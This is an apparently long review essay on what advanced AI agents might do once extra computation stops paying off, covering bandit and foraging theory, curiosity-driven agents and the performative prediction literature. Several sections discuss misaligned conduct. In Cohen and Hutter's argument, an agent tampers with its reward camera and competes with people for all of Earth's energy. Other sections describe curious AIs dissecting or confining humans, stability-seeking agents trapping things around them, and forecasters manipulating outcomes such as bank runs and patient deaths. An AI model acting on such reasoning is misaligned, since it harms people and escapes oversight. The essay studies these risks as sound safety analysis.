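Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) object in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a computer doesn't have to put its waste into the background radiation. To erase bits, it needs *negentropy*, a measure of how far a system is from its most disordered state. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. For example, heat flowing from a hot rock to a cold rock can drive an engine that erases memory, with the cold rock absorbing the disorder. This works until the rocks reach the same temperature,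 and the total number of erasures is the same whether the engine runs today or in a trillion years.

The universe is full of hot and cold rocks, so to speak, and a civilization gives up nothing by using them now. Waiting helps only after it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought all of it to one temperature. If that matter is then $x$ times as warm as the surrounding radiation, the number of further erasures is

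$$N = \frac{C\,(x - 1 - \ln x)}{k\ln 2},$$

where $C$ measures how much heat the matter holds per degree. If the radiation is half as warm as the matter, the bracket equals 0.31. If it is a hundredth as warm, the bracket equals 94, so patience multiplies the result by about 300. A civilization that instead used up each tiny temperature difference as it appeared would get almost nothing, because halving the size of the steps doubles their number but quarters the gain from each.

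Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling sky is an extra reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible. Even cold, inert matter could be used to trap background radiation, which could then absorb disorder. They caution that their model, like the original argument, leaves out much of real cosmology. But the objection about negentropy looks sound, and it means that an agent that wants as much computation as possible has no reason to rest while there is anything left to acquire.

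### Lazy by design

Designers might try to make an idle agent directly, by making one that dislikes effort. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a person who hates doing more work than necessary and sees a way to create a servant that will do all of it from now on. The lazy person builds the servant, which isn't lazy. A shorter version, *Can we just make it lazy?*, adds that a lazy AI might rewrite itself to be hard-working if that took little enough effort.

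Whether the agent does nothing after it stops acquiring computation depends on whose effort it dislikes. Suppose a year of forecasting takes 100 units of effort, and building an assistant that could do it takes 10. An agent that counts only its own effort builds the assistant and saves 90 units in the first year. If it also counts the assistant's effort, and the assistant needs 100 units to do the forecasting, the total is 110, so the agent does the forecasting itself. A designer would therefore need the agent to dislike effort made on its behalf by anything it builds, pays or persuades.

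Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training could produce this behavior. Developers could penalize an AI for doing too much on many practice problems, but they expect this to be a superficial fix that fails once the AI is capable enough to do something like cure cancer, or starts modifying itself. Their main reason is that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable plan than "push a little, but not too much, and build nothing that pushes harder". They also expect companies to avoid lazy AIs because customers want hard-working ones.

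The point about customers is persuasive. The claim about simplicity is a judgement based on past research, and nobody has shown that it holds for every way of training an AI. A lazy agent would also have reasons to hesitate before making a servant. It would dislike supervising one, and the servant could take its resources, which is why Gans's paperclip maker refuses to switch on a helper. An agent that has finished a one-off job has no work to hand over, so the objection is strongest for an agent with a recurring job, such as a wheat forecaster.

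### Protecting a perfect reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that even an agent that already gets the highest possible reward would go on acquiring resources to protect that reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) had reviewed arguments that a general reinforcement learner has an incentive to gain power so that it can control its own reward.

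Cohen and Hutter explain the newer argument in an article for The Decoder. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. The reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera reads, so the agent can't tell which one determines the reward. To find out, it holds a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, and from then on the agent cares about what the camera reads. It can show the camera a 1, but an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a worried human might still interfere. More energy can always reduce that risk a little more, so the agent competes with people for all the energy on Earth.

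In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out almost certain that the reward comes from the box and not from the camera.
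4. It can test the two possibilities without giving up much reward.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it enough power to secure its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any contest it is possible to win.

The argument does not apply to some agents. For a chess program, Cohen thinks the third assumption fails, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler idea than "I am on a planet where a computer decides whether I have won". Cohen has also designed an agent to violate the second assumption. And an agent with a short enough horizon gains little from protecting its reward. Suppose an agent can earn one unit of reward per second, and a stronger fortress would cut the chance of losing it all from one in a million to one in ten million. Over a million years, the fortress adds about 28 million units of expected reward, but for an agent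 that cares only about its next five rewards, it adds less than a hundred-thousandth of a unit.

The interviewer suggested that the agent would weigh protection against the resources it uses. Cohen replied that people feel that using energy is bad, but that it's unclear how to build this into an agent that only maximizes reward. If designers reduce the reward for each unit of energy used, the agent also has a reason to tamper with the energy meter. But a penalty that the agent couldn't escape would make it stop adding protection at some point, so the conclusion that it would want all the available energy depends on there being no such penalty.

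Turner raises a different objection, that trained agents don't pursue reward. Training is like breeding dogs for a trick, where the breeder keeps the best performers and the puppies need never learn that they were being selected. Cohen replies that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks has to work out what counts as success, just as someone playing a long series of new video games has to watch the score. Cohen also doubts that an agent could maximize reward much better than any person without trying to. This shows that a versatile agent must use some signal as evidence about its task, but not that it values the signal for its own sake. Students learn from their marks without all wanting to forge them, and whether a trained AI would be more like the honest students is still an open question.

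If Cohen is right, switching off an agent with a perfect reward is more dangerous than switching off the forecaster whose job ended in August, because the agent still has future reward to lose.

### What AI agents do without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) studied how AI agents behave when nobody gives them a task. The study ran six language models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, and the system immediately started the next cycle with the agent's full history. The agents could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who answered briefly, but they couldn't run code or act on anything outside the system.

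None of the 18 agents idled. Seven gave themselves projects, including all the GPT-5 and o3 agents. One o3 agent invented an algorithm based on ants that leave warning scents and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it worked through the code in text and found four bugs. Four agents ran experiments on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes. The other seven, including all three Opus agents, wrote philosophy about their own nature.

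This is weak evidence about what a rational agent would choose once it had no use for more resources. The agents were told that they could do what they wanted, but also that they were built for continuous exploration and should choose what to explore. They could not stop for good, because the system would restart them, and they had not been told to save anything that thinking used up. Szeider attributes the patterns to the models' training on human writing and does not claim that the patterns reflect self-awareness.

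Szeider also used settings that allow little randomness, so three runs of one model are not much like three independent trials, and the consistency between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Ten cycles may be too few to show whether an agent would eventually run out of things to do.

No agent asked for greater capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. That fits the low rates of resource-seeking that Propensity Labs found, but the agents had little opportunity to seek resources because they could ask for more only by messaging the operator. The o3 agents sent an average of 0.7 messages per run.

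## Exploring for new things to predict

Unlike Szeider's agents, the wheat forecaster has to spend resources on its experiments. Once its harvest forecasts stop improving, it could turn to a subject where it still has a lot to learn, such as soil fungi or grain prices, but it would need new instruments and would start as a beginner.

### When to leave an exhausted field

In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov asked how long an animal should feed in one patch, such as a berry bush, before travelling to the next. The animal finds food more slowly the longer it stays. Charnov's answer, the *marginal value theorem*, is that it should leave when its rate of gain falls to the average rate for the whole habitat, including travel time.

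Suppose all patches are alike. Let $g(t)$ be the total gain after a time $t$ in one patch and $\tau$ the time it takes to reach the next. The average rate is $g(t)/(t+\tau)$, which is highest where

$$g'(t) = \frac{g(t)}{t+\tau}.$$

The rule also applies to fields of study. Suppose an agent gains a total of $10\sqrt{t}$ points of accuracy from studying any field for $t$ months, and needs four months to set up its instruments in a new field.

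| Months in each field | Points gained per field | Monthly gain on leaving | Average monthly gain, set-up included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 20 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 30 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 40 | 1.25 | 2.0 |

The agent should move on after four months, while it is still learning. If setting up took nine months, it should stay for nine. If it enters a rare field with half as much to learn, it should leave after one month, because by then its monthly gain has fallen to 2.5 points.

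Animals roughly follow the rule. In an experiment Cowie published in 1977, great tits stayed longer in each patch when the patches were farther apart. Guinea pigs and armadillos also behaved broadly as the theorem predicts, but used up each patch more thoroughly than it predicts. They may have needed the extra time to find out how good the patch was. Stephens (1988) points out in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways* that the forager in the model already knows this. An exploring agent usually has to find out how much there is to learn in a field while exploring it.

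The theorem also assumes there is always another patch, so it covers when to change subjects but not when to stop exploring. And it requires a common measure of gain. Our forecaster, for example, values a discovery about fungi only as far as it improves the wheat forecast.

### Settling for good on the worse option

Decision theorists study when to stop exploring with the *two-armed bandit*, a problem named after the slot machine. An agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs and learns about an option only by trying it. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle's story that the problem so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it on Germany as sabotage.

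A simple example shows how exploration ends. A farmer knows that an old seed gives a good harvest in half of all years. A new seed does so in either 80% or 20% of years, and the farmer thinks the two rates are equally likely. The farmer can plant only one of the two seeds each year, and values each year's harvest 10% less than the one before.

Each good year with the new seed quadruples the odds that it is better than the old one, and each bad year divides them by four. Under the best policy, the farmer plants the new seed until bad years outnumber good ones by two, then returns to the old seed permanently. By then, the chance that the new seed is better is 1 in 17. Another trial would lose about 0.26 of a good harvest on average, and the information from it would be worth only about 0.02. But if the new seed is better, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the farmer will abandon it because of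 early bad luck.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, proved that the same thing can happen to a shop that doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price. Even if the shop follows the best possible policy, it can end up charging the wrong price forever. Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, attribute this to the opportunity cost of experiments, which is the profit a shop gives up by not charging the price that currently looks best. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) shows that an agent that has stopped experimenting sees no more results, so its beliefs stay the same and it never resumes. Only information from elsewhere, such as a neighbour's harvest, could change its beliefs.

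This result depends on discounting. If the farmer valued each harvest only 1% less than the last, it would be best not to give up on the seed until bad years outnumbered good ones by three, and the chance of abandoning a better seed would fall to 1 in 64. Francetich and Kreps (2019) note in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II* that some chance of a permanent mistake remains as long as the agent discounts at all. An agent that cares only about its long-run average can avoid the mistake. In their model, it could try everything available in periods 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise do whatever looks best. It would almost certainly learn the truth. It would never stop exploring, but exploration would take up a shrinking share of its time, with about 10 tests in the first thousand periods and 20 in the first million.

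Discounting doesn't always lead to ignorance, either. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a more general problem and found that the agent's beliefs converge in the long run, but that the best policy leads to the truth only in some cases.

### Perfect predictions from an ignorant agent

An agent can also stop learning without noticing that it has anything left to learn. In an example from Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, a seller knows that one of two formulas gives the chance that a customer will buy at a price $p$:

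$$1.4 - 0.9p \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.8 - 0.3p.$$

At a price of 1, both formulas give a 50% chance that the customer buys. Suppose the seller thinks the second formula has a two-thirds chance of being right and always sets the price that should earn the most from the next customer. With that belief, the seller charges exactly 1. Whether or not the customer buys, the seller learns nothing about which formula is right, so it charges 1 again.

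Its sales forecasts are now as good as those of someone who knows the right formula, and more computation or more sales at this price could not improve them. But it earns 0.50 per customer, and it could earn 0.54 if the first formula is right or 0.53 if the second is. An agent that judged its knowledge by its prediction errors would conclude that it had finished learning.

The seller in this example looks only one customer ahead. Harrison and colleagues show that two modified versions of its policy, which keep learning about demand, limit the total expected loss to a fixed amount however many customers arrive. But they also report a 1984 result by Andrew McLennan that even a seller that plans ahead can get stuck at the uninformative price if it discounts future profits. An agent's predictions can therefore stop improving because of its own habits, and an easy way to check is to do something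 unusual now and then.

### Wanting knowledge for its own sake

The farmer gives up on the new seed because the farmer values knowledge only as a means to harvests. The knowledge-seeking agent, which has no lasting use for a delusion box, wants knowledge for its own sake and values other things as means to it. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* introduced it as an agent that needs no teacher to set it tasks or give it rewards.

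Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed a version for worlds that contain randomness. The agent gives each hypothesis $\nu$ about its world a probability $w(\nu)$. Its uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities, measured in bits:

$$H(w) = -\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu).$$

The expected information gain from an action $a$ is the agent's present entropy minus the entropy it expects to have after seeing the result $e$:

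$$H(w) - \sum_e P(e\mid a)\,H(w\mid a,e).$$

The agent follows the plan with the highest expected total. Before anyone has planted the new seed, a knowledge-seeking farmer has one bit of uncertainty about it, and the first season removes 0.28 bits on average. When the ordinary farmer gives up, 0.32 bits remain, and another season should remove about 0.07. Planting the old seed would remove none, since the farmer already knows how often it succeeds. The knowledge-seeking farmer therefore keeps planting the new seed, however bad the harvests are.

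The agent values information rather than surprise, and the difference matters when the world contains randomness. A related design, the entropy-seeking agent, wants observations that it can't predict. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both designs eventually do as well as possible by their own standards in any world without randomness that a computer could simulate. But the old seed's harvest is a coin toss every year, so an entropy-seeking farmer would plant it forever and learn nothing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the same distraction by noise, and *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates it in a small simulated world, where entropy-seeking agents watch a source of noise indefinitely while the agent that wants information gain ignores it.

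The agent designed by Orseau and colleagues also avoids traps it could never escape, because a trapped agent has little left to learn. It learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, so it doesn't need to burn a field to find out what would happen.

Eventually there may be nothing left to learn. The information the agent expects to gain over its whole life can't exceed the uncertainty it started with. If that uncertainty was finite, the gains must shrink towards zero. With infinitely many hypotheses it can be infinite, and then there is no such limit. Once the agent has settled every question, all actions score zero, so it has no reason to gather resources, stay switched on or preserve anything, including any people it had kept as a source of data. It also has no reason to stop what it is doing. Its behaviour would depend on details its designers may never have thought about,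 such as how the program breaks ties.

The agent could use a great deal of energy before it reaches that point. Its only goal is to gain information, so it would run an enormous experiment for a thousandth of a bit if it had no better use for the energy. Designers can prevent this by giving the agent other goals as well. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes an agent called BayesExp, which pursues ordinary rewards and explores in bursts only when it expects to gain more information than a threshold amount. But the threshold falls towards zero over time, so a question too small to investigate today may set off a burst of exploration later.

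### Curiosity and the noisy television

These ideal agents calculate instantly, so they learn everything they can from their data as soon as it arrives, but a real agent may find a pattern in records it has had for years. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who began building models of artificial curiosity in the early 1990s, proposed rewarding agents for such discoveries.

Schmidhuber's proposal relies on the link between prediction and compression. An agent can store an observation to which it gave a probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better predictions make for shorter files. Let $C(m,h)$ be the number of bits needed to store the agent's history $h$ using a model $m$, including the bits that describe the model. When learning replaces an old model with a new one, the agent's reward is

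$$C(m_{\text{old}},h) - C(m_{\text{new}},h).$$

Suppose a rainfall record takes up 10,000 bits. The agent notices that wet years come in a cycle and can now store the record in 9,000 bits, so it receives a one-time reward of 1,000. It gets no further reward from a record it fully understands, and none from pure noise, which no model can shorten, so it gets bored with both and moves on.

An agent like this can earn rewards by thinking harder about old data, so it would want computation even if it never made another observation. It might also invent easy puzzles and solve them one after another, which would use computation but reveal nothing about the world. And it may give up on hard subjects too soon, because the first months of work on them often bring no progress.

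Many engineers have used a simpler reward, the size of the agent's prediction error. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents with no other reward. The agents got surprisingly far in many video games, partly because dying sent them back to an opening scene they could already predict, and so earned them little reward. But when the researchers put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel, it couldn't predict the next picture, and learning slowed drastically. With longer training, some agents still learned to reach the goal.

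In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, published the same year, Burda and colleagues instead had the agent predict the output of a fixed, randomly generated neural network that processed what the agent was seeing. The same picture always gives the same output, so the agent no longer gets a reward just because the next event is random. This agent beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, a game at which most earlier agents had failed. But a television that endlessly showed new pictures could still distract it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2022) had the agent also estimate how unpredictable each event is, and gave it less reward for events that look like noise.

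No agent with limited computation can always tell noise from a pattern it hasn't found yet. For example, a well-encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key. A curious agent will therefore sometimes waste effort on noise and sometimes give up on a subject just before finding a pattern. Extra computation can reduce both mistakes.

### Does curiosity come with intelligence?

Schmidhuber and Burda built curiosity into their agents. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another supplement to their book, that a superintelligence would probably not develop it on its own. They accept that an agent with no interest in new information would do badly, but they say an agent can investigate things because it estimates that the information will be useful, without enjoying the process.

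Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent can learn from experience which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating, even if it can't foresee a particular discovery, such as treasure under an odd patch of soil. It might always investigate a strange squawk in the bathroom, but dig up discoloured soil only when digging takes little effort. They doubt that human curiosity is very good at this, since people enjoy stories about Thor's thunderbolts but find the physics of lightning dull.

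Such an agent also wouldn't make itself curious for the pleasure of it. An agent that wants only titanium cubes can correctly predict that it would enjoy being curious, but it declines because it also correctly predicts that it would then make fewer cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to offering someone a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. People open car doors to get into cars, and the pill wouldn't improve their driving.

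To show how such an agent would stop exploring, they imagine one that controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat as much cheesecake as possible, weighted by tastiness. It uses up one galaxy over a million years, trying every plausible recipe until further improvements become negligible. Then it turns the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that forever. Exploring uses only a billionth of its resources, so it is worthwhile if it makes the cheesecake even slightly more than a billionth better.

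The essay *thinking (ever better) will continue* rejects the idea that a period of thought would be followed by a period of enjoyment. It argues that there will probably always be important problems left, because "how should one think?" has no final answer and mathematics shows no sign of running out of questions. It also argues that thinking and enjoying aren't separate activities, since much of what advanced minds do and enjoy is thinking. The essay estimates that, at the pace of 2024, thought would not end for more than 10 billion years. But it allows that energy use and computation might grow quickly for a while and then slow down for a long time, and that intelligence might do something similar.

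An endless supply of problems seems plausible, especially in mathematics, but not every agent would have a reason to solve them. The cube-maker has no use for most theorems, and the claim that advanced minds enjoy thinking is about their goals, which intelligence alone doesn't determine. Yudkowsky and Soares have the better argument on that point, but their conclusion covers only the emotion of curiosity. An agent without that emotion may still explore for a million years if it has enough to gain. They also concede that current language models could acquire curiosity as a final goal, as people did through evolution. An agent that started with curiosity might keep it, though they think it could well replace the drive with a more efficient calculation.

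### How exploration restarts acquisition

An agent that stops buying computers and starts exploring may soon want computers again, because new data can make additional computation more useful. Under the Hoffmann scaling law for language models, if the supply of text ran out at 10 trillion tokens, increasing training from $10^{26}$ to $10^{27}$ operations would reduce the loss by about 0.015. With as much new text as the model could use, the same increase would reduce it by about 0.032, roughly twice as much.

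Exploration also needs materials and energy. The finest detail a telescope can resolve depends on the width of its mirror, so seeing detail ten times finer requires a mirror ten times as wide, with a hundred times the area. The image of the same patch of sky then has a hundred times as many pixels to store and process. Salamon's agent, which devotes everything to a slim chance of new physics, would face similar demands from its experiments.

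If instruments and computers are worth buying only together, an agent that considers them separately may stop too soon. Suppose a new satellite costs 3 million dollars and is worth 2 million to the wheat forecaster. More computers cost 1 million and are worth nothing with the present data. The forecaster should buy neither alone. But if the computers could turn the satellite's images into a forecast worth 6 million, the forecaster should buy both, for a net gain of 2 million.

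## Watching the world without changing it

The wheat forecaster could also learn by leaving the fields alone. Each harvest depends partly on weather beyond the predictability horizon, so the forecaster has to wait to find out what happens. If it paid half the farmers to irrigate, it would learn about irrigation but not how those farms would have coped with a dry year without irrigation. Some interference is also permanent, since nobody can restore a wild meadow's exact mix of plants after ploughing it. An agent that values such data therefore has a reason to observe without interfering.

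### Interesting humans and the cosmic zoo

Elon Musk applied similar reasoning to people in July 2023, when he introduced his AI company xAI. He proposed making its AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible, on the theory that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system are probably less interesting than we are. If so, an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to keep us. Musk preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

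Fifty years earlier, the astronomer John Ball had attributed the same restraint to extraterrestrials. *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) suggests that intelligent life may be almost everywhere, and that we see no sign of it because it has set us aside in a "wilderness area or zoo". Nielsen's *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (2015) quotes Ball's prediction that we will never find these observers, because they don't want us to and have the technology to prevent it. That makes the hypothesis very hard to test. It also requires every civilization within reach to show restraint. If there were 100 civilizations and each independently had a 99% chance of staying hidden, the chance that all did would be about 37%.

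Some scientists still take the zoo hypothesis seriously. Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024) describes a paper in which Crawford and Schulze-Makuch ask whether the only alternative is that there are no other technological civilizations. An empty sky is equally compatible with both answers, so we can't infer from it how a superintelligence would treat an interesting species.

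### What an intact source is worth

Suppose the forecaster controls a valley of wild wheat. It could clear the valley for solar panels, which are worth 100 units to it. There is a 30% chance that a new crop disease will appear within a year and make the living plants worth 300 units. Otherwise they are worth nothing.

Keeping the valley forever has an expected value of at most 90 units, so clearing it looks better. But the forecaster can also wait a year, then keep the valley if the disease has appeared and clear it if not. If it values next year's gains 10% less than this year's, waiting is worth

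$$0.9 \times (0.3 \times 300 + 0.7 \times 100) = 144 \text{ units}.$$

The extra 44 units are the *option value* of waiting. Waiting has this value because the forecaster can clear an intact valley later but can't restore a cleared one. If the chance of the disease were below about 5.6%, the forecaster would do better to clear the valley immediately.

Being able to copy the plants' genes can make clearing the valley the better choice. Suppose the forecaster can record the genes for free before clearing, and the record would be worth a share $s$ of what the living plants would be worth. Clearing now and keeping the record is then worth $100 + 81s$ units, which exceeds 144 when $s$ is above about 54%.

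### Fruit flies and relics

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and that the flies usually fare badly as a result. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Even if it began by studying happy humans, it could lose interest in them, just as scientists have built colonies of contented rats, learned what they wanted to know, and gone back to testing how long a rat will swim before it drowns.

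Alexander also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study people. An AI could dissect a few thousand of them, work out the general principles and run simulations from then on. Sampling theory supports his argument, because the error in an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With 10,000 randomly chosen people, an agent could estimate any human average to within about 1% of the typical difference between individuals. Keeping the other eight billion would make the estimate more precise, but the agent may not need the extra precision.

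A sample of people can't show what a whole civilization will do next, as a defender of Musk could point out, and chaos probably prevents any simulation from following our actual history for long. These limits matter only to an agent that wants to know what happens in this particular world, because one studying how civilizations generally behave would learn more from a million rough simulations than from watching a single real civilization.

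Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would be curious at all. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they argue that even an AI that valued fascination would have better options than studying humans. It could use our matter and energy to build other minds to study, and for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds would not be human. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* makes a similar point about xAI, arguing that happy, healthy, free people are not a particularly efficient way to produce truths.

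That conclusion depends on how the AI's interest in new things diminishes. The Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's light, so an agent that had studied everything else nearby might well leave that light to an unusual planet. But it would still have to prefer the Earth with us on it to anything else it could make from the planet, which is a much stronger condition than finding us interesting.

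Even an AI that preserved something of humanity might not preserve anything we care about. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that values us as historical relics and keeps our brains in amber or stores a file recording where our atoms used to be. In the most plausible story they know of where people survive, the AI sells its records to distant aliens, who run digital copies of humans in a zoo. An observer could study people without giving them freedom or company, and one that wanted to see how they respond to hardship would have a reason to cause it.

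### Making the world easier to predict

The forecaster could reduce the irreducible loss in its predictions only by changing the fields themselves. Suppose its error is 3%, and two of those three percentage points come from hailstorms that nobody can foresee. Putting nets over the fields would remove those two points, which another data centre couldn't do. So when returns to computation flatten, changing the world may become the easiest way left to improve a forecast, and an agent whose final goal is accuracy would then have a reason to intervene.

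*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng et al., 2019) trained agents to make their surroundings predictable. During each game, an agent kept a running model of the situations it had met so far. It earned more reward when a new situation was less surprising under this model, with surprise measured as in the dark-room debate. It therefore did best by staying in familiar circumstances. The paper illustrates this with a robot outdoors in changeable weather. Building a shelter is new to the robot, but once it is inside, little surprises it.

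In Tetris, falling blocks pile up in endless new patterns unless the player clears them away. After 3,000 rounds of training, the surprise-minimizing agent played almost perfectly and never lost, although its reward had nothing to do with the score. It matched an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles, and their play got worse. Berseth and colleagues also measured how varied the agents' experiences were in a shooting game where enemies throw fireballs. Compared with random play, surprise-minimizing agents reduced this measure by 43.1, and a novelty-seeking method reduced it by 0.3. Berseth and colleagues explain that in an unstable world, a novelty-seeking agent can earn reward by watching things change, while a surprise-minimizing agent has to intervene.

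The pattern was different in calmer games. In Berzerk, for example, the surprise-minimizing agents' experiences were about as varied as those of random players. Like an animal in a dark room, an agent that minimizes surprise has little reason to act where nothing disturbs it.

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applied the method to a practical problem by adding a small reward for avoiding surprise to an agent that managed energy use in a simulation. Energy use became steadier because the agent learned to stabilize what it observed.

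### Watching the particles or stopping them

An agent that sees only part of its world can avoid surprise by looking away. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared agents that handle this problem differently. In the main test, one room was empty and the other contained five moving particles. The agent saw a five-by-five patch of a fifteen-by-fifteen grid and could permanently stop any particle in view by tagging it. The researchers trained each kind of agent three times, for five million steps, and tested it on 50 episodes per training run.

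| What the agent was rewarded for | What it usually did |
|---|---|
| Seeing nothing surprising | Hid in the empty room |
| Gaining information about where things were | Found the particles and watched them |
| Keeping the state of the whole world, as it believed it to be, within a narrow range | Found the particles and stopped them |

The agent rewarded for information didn't stop the particles, because it could learn nothing more from a particle that never moved again. In a shooting game, it found a nearby monster and kept it in the centre of its view, while the agent rewarded for stability shot the monsters. Rhinehart and colleagues also tried a mixed reward in a room with a bouncing box. That agent tended to trap the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing in the gap. They suspect that the remaining movement gave the agent a little more information.

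These worlds were small and artificial, and the agents had few actions to choose from, but the results show that a modest change in an agent's objective can lead it to trap things instead of only observing them. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that a stability-seeking agent without safeguards might learn to trap or destroy the living things around it, unless it expected cooperation to be a better way to avoid uncertainty. An agent rewarded for gaining information might also interfere, by setting off chaotic events so that it has more to learn from them.

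### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike these agents, a system that only publishes forecasts can't act on its surroundings directly, but it can still affect the world if people read them. The AI researcher Abram Demski explored this in a 2019 short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a machine that can predict almost anything. An intern points out that its answers will shape events. If it predicts that stocks will rise, people will buy and push prices up. Later a character worries that a machine trained for accuracy might favour permanent tyranny because tyranny is easy to predict. The characters disagree about what the machine will do. Demski was very uncertain himself and didn't mean any of them to have the full answer.

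Nuño Sempere collected cases in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*. In the summer of 2014, a forecast projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 if nobody intervened. The alarm helped set off the international response that kept the number far lower. Governments have also made people easier to predict by imposing permanent surnames, partly to tax and conscript them more reliably. Prediction markets can instead make events harder to predict, since a trader who can bring about an unlikely event profits by betting on it first.

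Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, analyse a newspaper's AI that predicts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If it publishes a probability $p$ of a bank run, the actual probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Three forecasts are self-fulfilling: 10%, 60% and 90%. If we score the AI with the same logarithmic loss that developers use for language models, where lower is better, its options look like this:

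| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.25 |

The AI gets its lowest loss by publishing a forecast of about 97%, which makes a run almost certain. It has no goal of harming the bank, but in this example a near-certain run is easier to predict than an unlikely one. The forecast slightly overstates the danger because doing so makes the run more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast almost never exactly matches the probability it brings about. For questions with two possible answers and a forecaster of limited influence, they can design scores that bring the best forecast as close to honest as desired, but this is impossible with more than two answers.

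Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients when an AI predicts that their risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the AI predicts 90%, these patients get the care and the prediction is badly wrong. The AI scores best by predicting exactly 70%, in which case they don't get the care and most of them die.

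Hudson proposes asking at least two AI systems what would happen with and without the care, and scoring each by how much better it predicts than the others. Making the patients' outcomes easier to predict would then help every system equally, so none would gain from it. In small experiments, training with this score could remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

### What would make a predictor steer

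A forecast can change events without the predictor trying to change them. A predictor would favour forecasts that make the world more predictable only if something rewarded it for their effects. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that ordinary training wouldn't provide that reward. In his view, a model fitted to past cases would treat itself like any other object in the world, and it couldn't take its own forecast into account before making it. Demski replied in the comments that a predictor might have a good idea of what it was about to predict.

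Lukas Finnveden, another participant, drew a distinction that seems right. If developers train a model only on data that its predictions can't affect, and then stop training it, it probably won't look for self-fulfilling forecasts. If its forecasts affect the outcomes that developers score it on, then with enough searching, training should favour a model that finds them. Pretraining on existing text is the first case. A wheat forecaster whose developers retrain it every autumn, after farmers have acted on its spring forecast, is closer to the second.

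But repeated training doesn't always lead there. Hudson notes that in the hospital example, standard training would only push the forecast back and forth across the 70% line. The danger is greater if the model itself searches for the forecast with the best expected score, or if developers and customers keep whichever models are most accurate, for whatever reason. A model trained on historical data might also carry over a strategy that does harm once people act on its answers.

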